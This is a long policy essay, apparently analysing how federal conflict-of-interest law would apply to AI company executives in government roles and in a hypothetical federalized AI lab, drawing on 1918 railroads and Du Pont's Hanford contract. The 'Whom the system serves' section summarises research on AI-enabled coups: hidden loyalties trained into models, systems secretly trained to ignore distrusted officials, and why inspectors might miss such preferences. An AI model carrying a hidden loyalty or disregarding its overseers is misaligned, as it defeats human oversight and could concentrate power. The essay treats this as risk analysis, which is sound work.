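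Unlike Musk and Sacks, these employees receive a federal salary, so section 209's ban on outside pay applies to them. Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's property, on fixed dates if he is still employed. OPM asked the Justice Department whether an employee on unpaid leave could keep receiving these shares. On March 3, 2026, the department replied that he generally could.

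The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) uses the example of a hypothetical employee of "Company A", a large, publicly traded company with federal contracts. In December 2024, the company awards him stock that vests in 12 equal quarterly installments. In January 2026, he begins a year at a federal agency. Four installments vest while he is there, so if the award was worth $600,000, he receives $200,000 in shares that year on top of his government pay.

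The department saw no violation because the law forbids only payment for government work, which requires "an intentional, direct link" between the payment and the work. Company A had made the award before anyone discussed the Tech Force, and the shares would have vested in the same way if he had taken leave for another reason. The reasoning resembles Robert Jackson's 1940 opinion on professors but sets more conditions. The new opinion says a company should give employees on government leave the same benefits as those on comparable leave, and should make any discretionary stock awards before it decides whom to nominate, because it could otherwise reward an employee for going.

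The conflict comes from the incentives the stock gives the employee once he is in government, not from the company's reasons for promising it, which the argument explains well. A footnote in the opinion quotes a federal appeals court's finding that such awards "align the employees' financial incentives with those of the company". Every three months, this employee has a reason to want a higher share price. He must also remain Company A's employee to get the shares, so he cannot cut ties with it without losing money.

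OPM asked the department to assume that Tech Force members would stay out of any matter affecting their companies. How well this works depends on the job. An engineer from a cloud-computing company could easily avoid working on its contracts. But if he is modernizing an agency's records, he may choose a file format or security standard that suits some suppliers better than others, and he would have to recognize that choice as a conflict before he could step aside. The department suggested that a company with unusually close ties to an agency might avoid sending people there, but did not think the law required this.

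The recruits' limited authority is a better safeguard. OPM told the department that the recruits would work on particular projects and not make policy, and Kupor promised in a Fortune interview (2026) that they would not make procurement decisions. One engineer on loan can do much less for his company than a branch chief at the War Production Board could. Briefly's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* quotes Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asking why the government was replacing its own workforce with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". Her question concerns the program as a whole. If agencies come to depend on borrowed managers, they will have fewer permanent staff who can check those managers' advice.

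The opinion would resolve few questions for the head of an AI company, because the department did not consider the more complicated pay of top executives or stock in start-ups, whose practices vary too much for general advice.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump chose his next AI adviser from outside the industry, putting Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence"). The group is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and report within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. Its other members include Kupor, senior Defense Department official Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026), as well as Vice President Vance and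 Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Clayton is a lawyer who once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission. Between government posts he chaired Apollo Global Management, an investment company, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Apollo has put billions of dollars into financing AI and digital infrastructure, according to *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét* in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. If Clayton still owned Apollo stock, section 208 would apply to him, though Vance is exempt as Vice President.

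The administration does not appear to have published any conflict-of-interest rules specific to the force. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force reportedly adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study AI risks. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

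David Sacks, the council's co-chairman, took the position when he left the White House. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the council will carry out the study. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a critical profile, says Craft's investments include Anduril, a weapons company, and Replit, which makes AI programming tools. As a member of an advisory committee, Sacks may now qualify for a waiver on easier terms than he needed in 2025.

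Sacks's holdings do not make his advice predictable. In September 2026 he supported the idea of a slowdown and told the leading AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to begin one. He could have been putting safety ahead of his investments, or telling the companies to act so that the government would not have to.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and its AI research, is also on the council. His appointment is the clearest 2026 case of a serving AI-company executive joining a federal body that deals with AI developers. But the council can only advise, and the force has other sources of advice. If the study recommended outside control of advanced models, Zuckerberg would be advising on limits to his own company unless he recused himself from that part.

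The companies have so far taken on most of the supervision themselves. Under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September, they agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with officials in early December, the White House announced that an independent board to review compliance should meet by January 31, 2027. The accord leaves each company's executives in charge and gives them no federal office.

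## Where an AI executive's loyalties would divide in a federalized lab

A federalized lab is an AI developer that the federal government operates or controls, whoever holds title to it. Such a lab is still hypothetical. As of early December 2026, nobody had reported a federal takeover of an American AI developer. Congress had not even passed the limits that the companies were asking for, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. This section considers a version in which the government decides which models the company trains and releases, the owners keep a claim to the property or to payment for it, and the chief executive stays, in much the same position as the railroad presidents in the first months of 1918.

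President Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies in June, Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long thought that the most advanced AI might be better as a government project, though he considers this unlikely on the present course, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), also doubts that most democracies will seize AI companies outright, and expects governments to gain influence over them through shareholdings, procurement and national-security vetoes.

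The government has already used something like a veto. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block all access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, and later let it restore access. OpenAI limited an early release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. In both cases the executives still worked only for their companies.

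### The price of the company

The government would owe the owners just compensation, and the chief executive would probably be one of the largest owners. In 1918 Congress based the railroads' payments on their average operating income over three years. That formula would not work for a company like Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. But Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the second quarter of 2026 was the first of the six quarters in the filing with an operating profit. A three-year average would almost certainly be negative, so the owners would insist on market value.

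Market value is hard to determine even for a listed company. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the stock opened the next day at $111.50 and closed its third session at $87.64. With about 18 billion shares, including options and other awards, the difference between those two prices is about $430 billion. Rumours of a takeover would move the price again, and each side's lawyers would argue over what it would have been without the rumours.

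An appraiser would therefore want forecasts, and the chief executive knows more than anyone about what the next model can do. He might have two defensible forecasts to choose from, one that assumes the company releases the model in the spring and another that allows a year for safety tests. The first would support a much larger award. If the government made him a federal employee, section 208 would keep him out of the claim unless he had a waiver, but the appraiser would still rely on plans and test results that the executive had approved for other purposes.

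An executive who owns 0.5 percent of a company valued at $1 trillion has a stake worth $5 billion. If the award rises by 10 percent, the government pays an extra $100 billion and he receives $500 million of it. A cabinet secretary earns about $250,000 a year, so he would have to serve 2,000 years to earn as much. Raising the award by one part in 20,000, a change too small for any appraiser to defend or dispute, would bring him a secretary's annual salary.

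Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a larger stake. He kept about 237 million shares after the public offering, including options and stock grants, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 1.3 percent of the company, and it was worth $19.7 billion at the offering price. A 10 percent increase in the award would bring him almost $2 billion more.

But he and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If he did, he would keep about $400 million of the increase, and the other $1.6 billion would go to charity. The pledges are not legally binding, and Canelakes quotes Anthropic's description of them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even if his pledge were binding, he would still care about the price. If he believes that $1.6 billion will save lives, he may press for it harder, and with a better conscience, than he would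 for another $400 million of his own.

The chief executive would not prepare the claim alone. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, holds 9.5 million shares, nearly all as options. Each option gains a dollar when the share price rises by a dollar, so a 10 percent increase from $83 would be worth about $79 million to him. The company has announced no comparable pledge from him. If the government barred the chief executive from the valuation and asked the finance department for the figures, it would still be relying on someone with a great deal to gain.

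### Returning the company

Railroad owners worried that the government would wear out their track. An AI company can lose its value if it stops releasing new models, because customers leave for a rival's newer model within months. A chief executive who expected the owners to get the company back would therefore have a reason to keep training new models, specifically ones that customers would buy.

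The government might have three months of computing power to allocate and want a system for finding weaknesses in military networks. The executive might recommend a general programming model instead, arguing that it could do the military work and other work too. He could be right, but the programming model would also be worth far more to the company after the government left, especially if the terms of return let the company keep whatever it had trained under federal control. The railroads' standard contract dealt with repairs and additions to physical property, so it offers little help with a model that a company trained using its own methods, government data and computers that both had paid for.

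The date of the company's return would matter to him too. Anthropic has to pay more than $70 billion for computing power over the twelve months after its offering, according to Business Today, and more than $450 billion by 2030. If the government stopped new releases, Anthropic would still owe that money. When officials asked him in the tenth month whether the next model was safe, he would know that saying yes would bring in revenue and probably speed up the company's return.

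The pressure on an executive need not be immediate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and the offering brought in about $79 billion more. This money would cover the first year's computing bill three times. An executive at a company with less cash would face more pressure.

The executive might also want federal control to last. If the government guaranteed the company's income and paid for its computers, the owners could do better than in open competition. AT&T gained higher telephone rates from federal control in 1919 before it pressed for the return of its lines. An AI executive who liked the arrangement could keep finding reasons to argue that the emergency had not ended.

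### Suppliers, shareholders and rivals

AI companies are tied to each other more closely than the railroads were. Alphabet and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in its initial public offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Microsoft and another chipmaker, AMD, have also invested. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Alphabet, Google's parent, is therefore a supplier and part-owner of Anthropic, and it also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind.

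If electricity ran short, the government might tell the chief executive to give up a third of the lab's computing power and let him choose which contract to cut. Cancelling Google's contract would hurt one of his company's largest shareholders, and he would need Google as a supplier when the owners got the company back. He could therefore favour Google even if he owned no Alphabet shares.

His personal investments could add to the problem, and the company's filings would not reveal them. The shareholder table in a prospectus covers only the company's own stock, and even there it can leave out a lot. Anthropic's table lists no shares for Yasmin Razavi, one of its directors. Funds managed by her firm, Spark Capital, own shares, but she disclaims ownership of them, as the rules allow.

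Elon Musk's position would be even more awkward. His company SpaceX owns xAI and also sells computing power to Anthropic, xAI's rival. If the government took over xAI and left Musk in charge, he would have to decide whether to keep supplying Anthropic or use the computers for xAI. The government would be asking him to weigh the country's interest in Anthropic's work against xAI's interest as a competitor.

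A takeover of xAI would also split Elon Musk's SpaceX, with the government controlling the AI business and SpaceX keeping the rockets and satellites. Moving a good engineer from xAI to the satellite business, or charging xAI a little more for a shared data centre, would shift value out of the part the government controlled. SpaceX went public in June 2026 as a single company worth $1.77 trillion, so the market had not valued xAI separately. A takeover of Google DeepMind would create the same problem at Alphabet.

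### Control after federal service

A railroad manager in 1918 could hope to return to his old job, but the founder of a federalized AI company may expect to regain control of the company, which no other employer can offer.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. A company owned by the seven founders holds the share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. The share pays nothing, and its votes do not depend on how much stock the founders own. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. A founder who resigned to serve the government could therefore lose both salary and influence over the company, even if they kept all their stock.

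The chief executive's loyalties could divide if the government wanted Anthropic to share its training methods. Officials might decide that three other developers needed the company's safety techniques at once, and that the techniques made no sense without the rest of the training process. The chief executive might agree that sharing was right for the country, but he would also know that he was giving away what made his company worth returning to. He might also find that two of the three developers had poor security.

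Executives below the founders would face the more familiar temptation to favor possible future employers. An official from one lab, put in charge of testing every lab's models, might hope for a job at any of them. Failing a rival's model would make it hard for him to apply there a few months later. Passing it would be safer for him, unless something went badly wrong with the model while people still remembered who had tested it.

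### Charities and trusts

AI executives also have duties to organizations meant to limit the influence of profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and held 26 percent of it when the company restructured in 2025. That stake was then worth about $130 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* in the New Indian Express.

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and the Foundation still held 26 percent, a 10 percent increase in the compensation award would bring the Foundation another $26 billion. Altman could ask for the increase without seeking any money for himself, which would make him more persuasive and the conflict harder to see. The conflict would remain because taxpayers would pay the $26 billion whether it went to medical research or personal luxuries.

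Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the stockholders' financial interests. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and the directors must also consider the people its conduct affects. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. The company intends the trustees to have no financial interest in it.

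The trust could help the government because its directors would not gain from a high share price. But it would also be a third party to which the chief executive had to answer. The government might order the lab to build a system for monitoring citizens' messages, and the trust's directors might think this contrary to the company's purpose. The company would have to obey a lawful order, but the chief executive would still have to decide whether to carry it out at once, fight it in court, or comply slowly in the hope that officials lost interest.

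The trust's independence in such a dispute is uncertain. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic also warned investors that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Outside stockholders could not assume that anyone with a majority of votes would put compensating them first.

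Anthropic has given its own charitable fund 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the end of the third trading day, and may add more if the company's value rises by half. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic's executives decide how to spend the money. A government in control of Anthropic would have to decide whether it also controlled the fund. If it left the giving to the chief executive, he would be working for the government while directing one of the world's largest charitable funds, and the fund's wealth would depend on how the government treated his company.

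### Beliefs about safety and speed

Executives' opinions about AI could divide their loyalties even without a financial stake. Amodei promised in November that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in a message quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors could read this as a warning that safety might cost them money. In a federalized lab, the political pressure he promised to resist might be a lawful order from the President.

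The government might order the lab to begin training a new model in March because China was catching up. A chief executive who thought the lab needed until June to test the last one could say so and obey, resign, or start late and blame a fault in the data. McAdoo accused some of the railroad presidents of this kind of obstruction, but anyone could check a train against its timetable or count the loaded cars standing in a yard. When Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks in 2026, few officials could have judged from outside whether the delay was too long or much too short.

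An executive who favoured speed might resist an order to stop training by keeping smaller experiments running and describing them as maintenance. If he believed that a hostile country would otherwise develop the technology first, he would consider himself loyal to the United States and the official who gave the order mistaken.

The current leaders mostly ask for limits, at least in public. On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress consider a 60-to-90-day pause before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government have the power to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass humans in intelligence. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs could afford the rules and small companies could not.

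Sacks has a point about who would bear the costs, but the same proposal can be good for both Anthropic and the public. Amodei's plan also goes against part of his company's strategy. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business is using AI to build better AI, because the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. A 60-day pause would slow this work. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. If the government took over one lab and paused it while the others continued, even a chief executive who had asked for pauses would have a strong reason to object.

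His employees' opinions would also influence him. Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The government could order a release but could not easily replace the researchers if they left. A chief executive might delay carrying out the order to keep them, which could be sound judgement about the lab as much as disloyalty.

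### Whom the system serves

The makers of an AI system have some power over whose instructions it follows, and the system can act on instructions for years after the person who shaped it has left. A locomotive, by contrast, runs the same way for anyone who knows the controls. If a federal manager favoured his old railroad in 1918, the favour lasted as long as his orders or the yard he had built.

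*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, examines this power. Anyone who seizes a country needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did most of these people's work, a small group could seize power without them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly build systems that obey them personally. Someone might give a system a hidden loyalty that remains after a government or army begins using it. Or a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a seizure of power. The paper considers heads of government as well as company executives.

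In a federalized lab, a single company would train the models used by many agencies, under an executive who already had several loyalties. The lab would have to decide what a model should do when an agency's instructions conflict with the company's. Even an executive with no wish to overthrow anyone might want the company's instructions to prevail, because he distrusted the agency and thought his own staff would be more careful. If he got his way, the model could keep putting the company first inside the Defense Department long after the emergency had ended, and selling all his stock would not change its behaviour.

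The most basic objection is that developers cannot yet reliably control their systems, so an executive could not count on a loyalty he had tried to build in. Altman and Brockman warned in November that even a well-designed system "vastly beyond our understanding" might be beyond human control. This makes a successful plot less likely, but an unreliable loyalty could still do harm. The longer-term worry also remains, since better methods of making AI obedient would also help a plotter.

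A second objection is that too many people would notice a model's preference for the company. Researchers choose the data, test the model and read its answers, and in a federalized lab the government could send its own inspectors. They could easily find a preference stated openly in the model's written rules, but a hidden one would be harder to find, and fewer people would be in a position to find it if AI systems did more of the research.

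Other companies' models would also limit what one executive could do. An agency that used systems from three developers could compare their answers, and an army that depended on none of them could refuse the executive's orders. This is a good reason to doubt that a single disloyal system could decide who governs the country, though a weaker one if the government had merged the leading laboratories or shut down all but one. The whole argument rests on reasoning about future systems, since nobody has documented an AI executive carrying out such a plan.

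### Executives without shares and officials with loyalties

Some chief executives would not have a fortune in company stock to defend. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that were still true, he would gain nothing from a larger compensation award, but OpenAI has since restructured, so his testimony is weak evidence of what he would gain now. An executive without equity could also have a stake in the lab's suppliers. Altman had invested in Helion, a fusion power developer, and a federalized lab would need enormous amounts of electricity.

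Executives also have a personal interest in avoiding disaster. An AI system that escaped control or helped someone make a biological weapon could kill an executive's family along with everyone else's. In this respect, his interests are closer to the public's than those of an official who kept copper from a shipyard in 1942, because the executive would share the harm his mistake caused.

The executive would face the same harm as the public but gain more from taking the risk. If releasing a model three months early raised the award by 10 percent, the executive with 0.5 percent would receive his $500 million, while most people would face the same small increase in risk and receive no money. He could care about safety as much as they do and still accept a risk that they would refuse. His judgement would be closer to the public's if the danger were immediate and obvious, because he could not use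 the money if he died.

The officials above the executive would have loyalties too. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says that Trump strongly opposes binding AI regulation and could veto most of what the new Congress might pass. Even if he owned no technology shares, a federal manager who owed his job to a president might order a release before an election, or give the president's party access to a system that he denied to its opponents.

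The government might also acquire the same financial interest as the companies. Altman has suggested that the leading developers each give it 5 percent of their stock, according to Engadget, though the talks were at an early stage and Congress would have to approve. Five percent of a $1 trillion company is $50 billion. Trump has boasted that the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel grew from $8.9 billion to more than $60 billion. An administration proud of such gains would not be a neutral judge of whether to hold back a profitable model.

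The executive's other loyalties could protect the public if the government gave a reckless order. A chief executive who answered to an independent trust, or who had promised customers not to release an unsafe model, would have grounds to refuse the order and people to support him. Clarence Randall of Inland Steel openly attacked the government's 1952 seizure of the steel mills while serving as one of its operating managers, and the steel companies that sued won in the Supreme Court. An AI executive could also object publicly or go to court. But he could instead secretly train the system to ignore officials he distrusted, and then no court would have the chance to decide whether he was right.

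## Ways of removing the conflict in a federalized lab

Plans for a federal AI project deal much more with guarding its secrets than with who should run it. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to join more or less voluntarily, in a partnership with cloud companies and the government that might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing. He did not want a "random CEO" in sole command, and he suggested in a footnote that the Senate should confirm the key officials. But he did not specify who would be in charge or discuss what that person might own. He complained that hardly anyone had thought about how to organize such a project.

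Later proposals give more detail about the organization but no more about its leaders' private interests. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought's researchers guessed that merging the Western labs would do more harm than good because it would give a small group too much power. They suggested several limits on a merged project but did not discuss who should lead it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on interviews in AI labs and federal agencies, names the Department of Energy as the most likely owner. Its open questions include the leaders' incentives and how to remove a leader who seems compromised. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features, none of which covers the leaders' shares or their ties to a company.

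*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on federal influence over the labs, distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it. The government may want control without ownership, in which case the executives could keep their shares while carrying out federal orders.

Two decisions are enough to compare the remedies. Suppose the government controls two AI companies. The first is worth $1 trillion, and its chief executive owns 0.5 percent of it, or 50 million shares at $100 each. Customers are waiting for its new model, but its safety researchers want three more months of tests. The delay would lower the company's value by 2 percent and cost the chief executive $100 million. The government is also considering whether he should share his company's secret training method with the second lab. Sharing it would lower the company's value by 5 percent and cost him $250 million.

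The right answer might be to release the model now, or to keep the method away from a lab with poor security. A good remedy would let someone who understands the question decide it without thinking about the $350 million.

### Leaving the company and selling the shares

The railroad managers of 1918 had to leave their companies but could keep their stock. The government could ask an AI executive to sell his stock as well as leave his company, and it would then have to decide how he sells it and at what price.

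He could not sell his shares on the stock exchange, because he would know about the coming takeover and the unreleased model, and securities law forbids insiders to trade on such knowledge. The government could instead buy the shares at their average price over the three months before the first public report of a takeover. If that average was $100, he would receive $5 billion in Treasury securities, and nothing he did afterwards would change the amount.

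The sale would have to be final. The executive would no doubt ask for a clause entitling him to the difference if a court later awarded the other stockholders more, since he would miss out on $500 million if the award were $110 a share. But with that clause, he would again gain from a higher award. An unlisted company has no daily share price, so the government would need to hire an appraiser or use the price investors paid in the last private sale.

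Forbidding an executive to sell his shares would make the conflict worse, because he could not escape a fall in their price. The government could instead freeze their value. A trustee would hold the shares, and when the executive left office, he would receive their frozen value of $5 billion plus interest, whatever the shares were then worth. The Treasury would not have to pay at once, but the arrangement works only if he receives money. If he expected to get the shares back, he would have a reason to protect their price while in office.

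Either version removes money as a motive in both decisions, but the executive might still hope to return to his company. Aschenbrenner expects the companies to go back to civilian business once the most dangerous period has passed. An executive who hopes to return might release the model early to keep customers, or hold back the method so that his old company keeps its lead. A three-year ban on returning would weaken the temptation, but the government would lose some more recruits.

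He would also keep his opinions. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on discussions with 12 current or former researchers at leading labs about the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system. Those with a financial interest in a lab and those without gave noticeably similar answers, which is weak evidence that selling shares would not change what people believe about the danger. But admitting to a high risk in private costs a researcher no money, while acting on it would cost the chief executive in the example $100 million.

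Many of the people the government most wanted would refuse to sell their shares. An executive who expected his $5 billion stake to double would be giving up another $5 billion. An Anthropic founder would have to give up a say in the votes that control the company, and Elon Musk could not divest from xAI without selling his stake in SpaceX. The executives most eager to accept $100 a share would include those who privately thought the shares were worth less, so willingness to sell is a poor way to choose a manager.

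The purchase would cost the Treasury less than it seems, because the government would get shares for its money. It would need to make the same offer to the finance chief, the head of research and anyone else with a large influence on the two decisions. If a hundred people together held 4 percent of the company, the government would be buying $40 billion of stock. It could then sell the shares to the public to avoid having a new financial interest of its own, though President Trump might prefer to keep them.

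### Standing aside

Recusal suits an official who has many duties and an investment that conflicts with only a few of them. The head of a lab has no duties outside it, and his decisions about how much computing power to use on a new model, which tests to run, whom to hire and what to charge all affect the value of his company. If he were a federal employee with 50 million shares, section 208 would keep him out of both test decisions and most of the others.

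Someone would have to take the chief executive's place. His deputy works for him and probably owns shares too. If an official from outside the company decided when to release models and what to share, that official would be running the lab and the chief executive would only be assisting.

He would also still influence the decisions he had withdrawn from. Suppose he withdraws from the decision about the three-month delay. He has already chosen the test team, approved its schedule and set its bonuses, and everyone on it knows which result he would prefer. If he moves two of its best engineers to another project for good technical reasons, the tests may take five months instead of three, making the decision harder for the official who replaces him.

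A waiver would let a founder take part lawfully. But David Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver relied on how little of his investments was at stake, and a founder's shares in his own lab may be nearly all of his wealth. An official in a hurry could still sign the waiver, but it would not change the $100 million or the $250 million.

Recusal would still be useful for side investments, such as shares in a power company that wanted to supply the lab. For the lab's own business, Congress could replace some of the executive's decisions with a standing rule. Forethought suggests one, though its purpose is to stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell rival projects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in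 method.

Under such a rule, the chief executive could not withhold an older model to protect the value of his shares. He might still dispute how much effective compute had gone into it. The rule covers only finished models, so it would not settle whether he had to hand over the secret training method.

### Running the lab for a dollar

In November 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build an atomic bomb, wanted the chemical company Du Pont to build and operate a plutonium plant. Du Pont was reluctant. Its officials estimated that even if everything went well the plant might reach regular production in 1945, and that the odds were poor, according to a history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. The Nuclear Museum says Groves then appealed to the company's patriotism and told it the President wanted the work to go ahead.

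Du Pont agreed but refused any profit. Critics had called the company one of the "merchants of death" after the First World War, and its leaders feared being accused of profiteering again. The contract paid the company's costs and a fixed fee of one dollar, and any profit was to go back to the government.

The plant, at Hanford in Washington State, made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Time's *How to Make a Buck* puts its cost at $350 million. General Electric took over from Du Pont in September 1946, according to Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951). The government was so slow to close the old contract that Du Pont received its one-dollar fee only shortly before it announced a second job on the same terms, building a plant for the hydrogen bomb. The government again paid all of Du Pont's costs, including the salaries of its staff on the project.

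The engineers at Hanford had little conflict of interest, even though they still worked for Du Pont and were not required to sever ties with it. Du Pont sold no plutonium to anyone else and had no competitor in the business, so a month's delay for safety would have cost it nothing. Its pessimistic estimate of 1942 also suggests that the arrangement produced candid advice, since a company hoping for a large profit would have had reason to sound more confident.

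The Atomic Energy Commission, which took charge of the bomb plants after the war, normally hired contractors to run its facilities. The contractor managed the plant, while the Commission set the objectives and controlled security, safety and spending. The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* reprints a passage in which the Commission compared its dealings with contractors to those between industrial companies and their branch offices. The department's national laboratories are still run under this kind of arrangement. Its *LBNL Contract*, for example, covers the management of the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California.

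An organizational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. The department's rule on *Organizational and consultant conflicts of interest* requires a clause on such conflicts in every contract to run one of its facilities. The contract must also restrict dealings between the people who run the facility and their parent company, including who may enter, what technical information may leave, and how else the parent may benefit from the work. The contractors impose similar terms on their own suppliers. UT-B, the company that runs the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, uses a clause titled *Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (2010) that also covers a supplier's affiliates and their successors. The contract for ORISE, a scientific institute also at Oak Ridge, includes a separate clause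 on a plan for managing these conflicts.

An AI company could put its lab's staff into a separate unit and run it for the government in return for its costs and a fixed fee. The government would take the revenue from the models, so the company would lose no sales by testing a new model for three more months. But the company would also have little reason to hurry, and the government might pay for three months of testing that was not needed. Because the government would own the results, it could order the unit to give its training method to the second lab. These restraints bind only the company, so a separate rule would have to require the managers to sell their shares.

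But Du Pont could afford to work for a dollar because it had a chemical business to go back to. The lab is almost all that Anthropic has, so its stockholders would expect to recover it when the contract ended, and would therefore care about the method after all. A university or a nonprofit could run the lab without that interest, if it could persuade the company's researchers to work for it.

The restraints on information would also be harder to enforce than at a plutonium plant. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that experts can convey some secrets about training AI in a ten-minute conversation, and that these secrets can save billions of dollars. An engineer who moved from the contract unit back to the parent company would still know them. Aschenbrenner cites Boeing as a hopeful example because it developed bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 passenger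 jet. A rival aircraft maker could have called this an unfair advantage.

The government would also have to pay for the computers. *America's Superintelligence Project* puts the large cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending in 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and doubts that the government could finance a whole project itself. Private investors have paid for most of the equipment so far and want a return on it. Under a cost-plus contract, taxpayers would pay the lab's bills for computing power. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic reportedly could not cancel about 80 percent of its commitments.

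The company would have to consent, as Du Pont did. Consent might take longer to get from a company like Anthropic, which publicly clashed with the Department of War in early 2026 over the military use of its models, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.

### An outside manager with the executives as advisers

The government could appoint a manager who has never worked at an AI company, perhaps the director of a national laboratory, and keep the former executives as advisers. The new manager would lose nothing by delaying the model or sharing the method, and would have no old company to go back to. If the Senate had to confirm him, as Aschenbrenner suggested, it could make him sell any AI stocks, as it made Charles Wilson sell his General Motors shares.

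He would have trouble judging whether the researchers really needed three months. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* thought AI moves too fast for the government to run such a project well from day to day. A well-known computer scientist from a university might do no better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and points out that the labs' own specialists might already be working for the project.

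The manager would therefore rely on the former chief executive, who still owns 50 million shares. He would need a waiver to advise lawfully on either question as a federal employee, and although he could advise freely as a private citizen, he would have the same $350 million at stake. Selling the shares would make his advice much more useful, but it would also remove the government's main reason for not letting him run the lab.

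The manager could at least ask people with opposite interests. The second lab's chief executive would gain from the secret method, and would probably exaggerate the benefits of sharing it as much as the first lab's chief executive exaggerates the dangers. A careful outsider who heard both could find out which facts they disagreed about and ask the researchers to check those.

Sharing the method would also require help from the people he had displaced. The second lab would need to know which data to use, which experiments had failed, and why the engineers had changed the settings halfway through a training run. A resentful expert could hand over every file but withhold anything that nobody thought to ask about.

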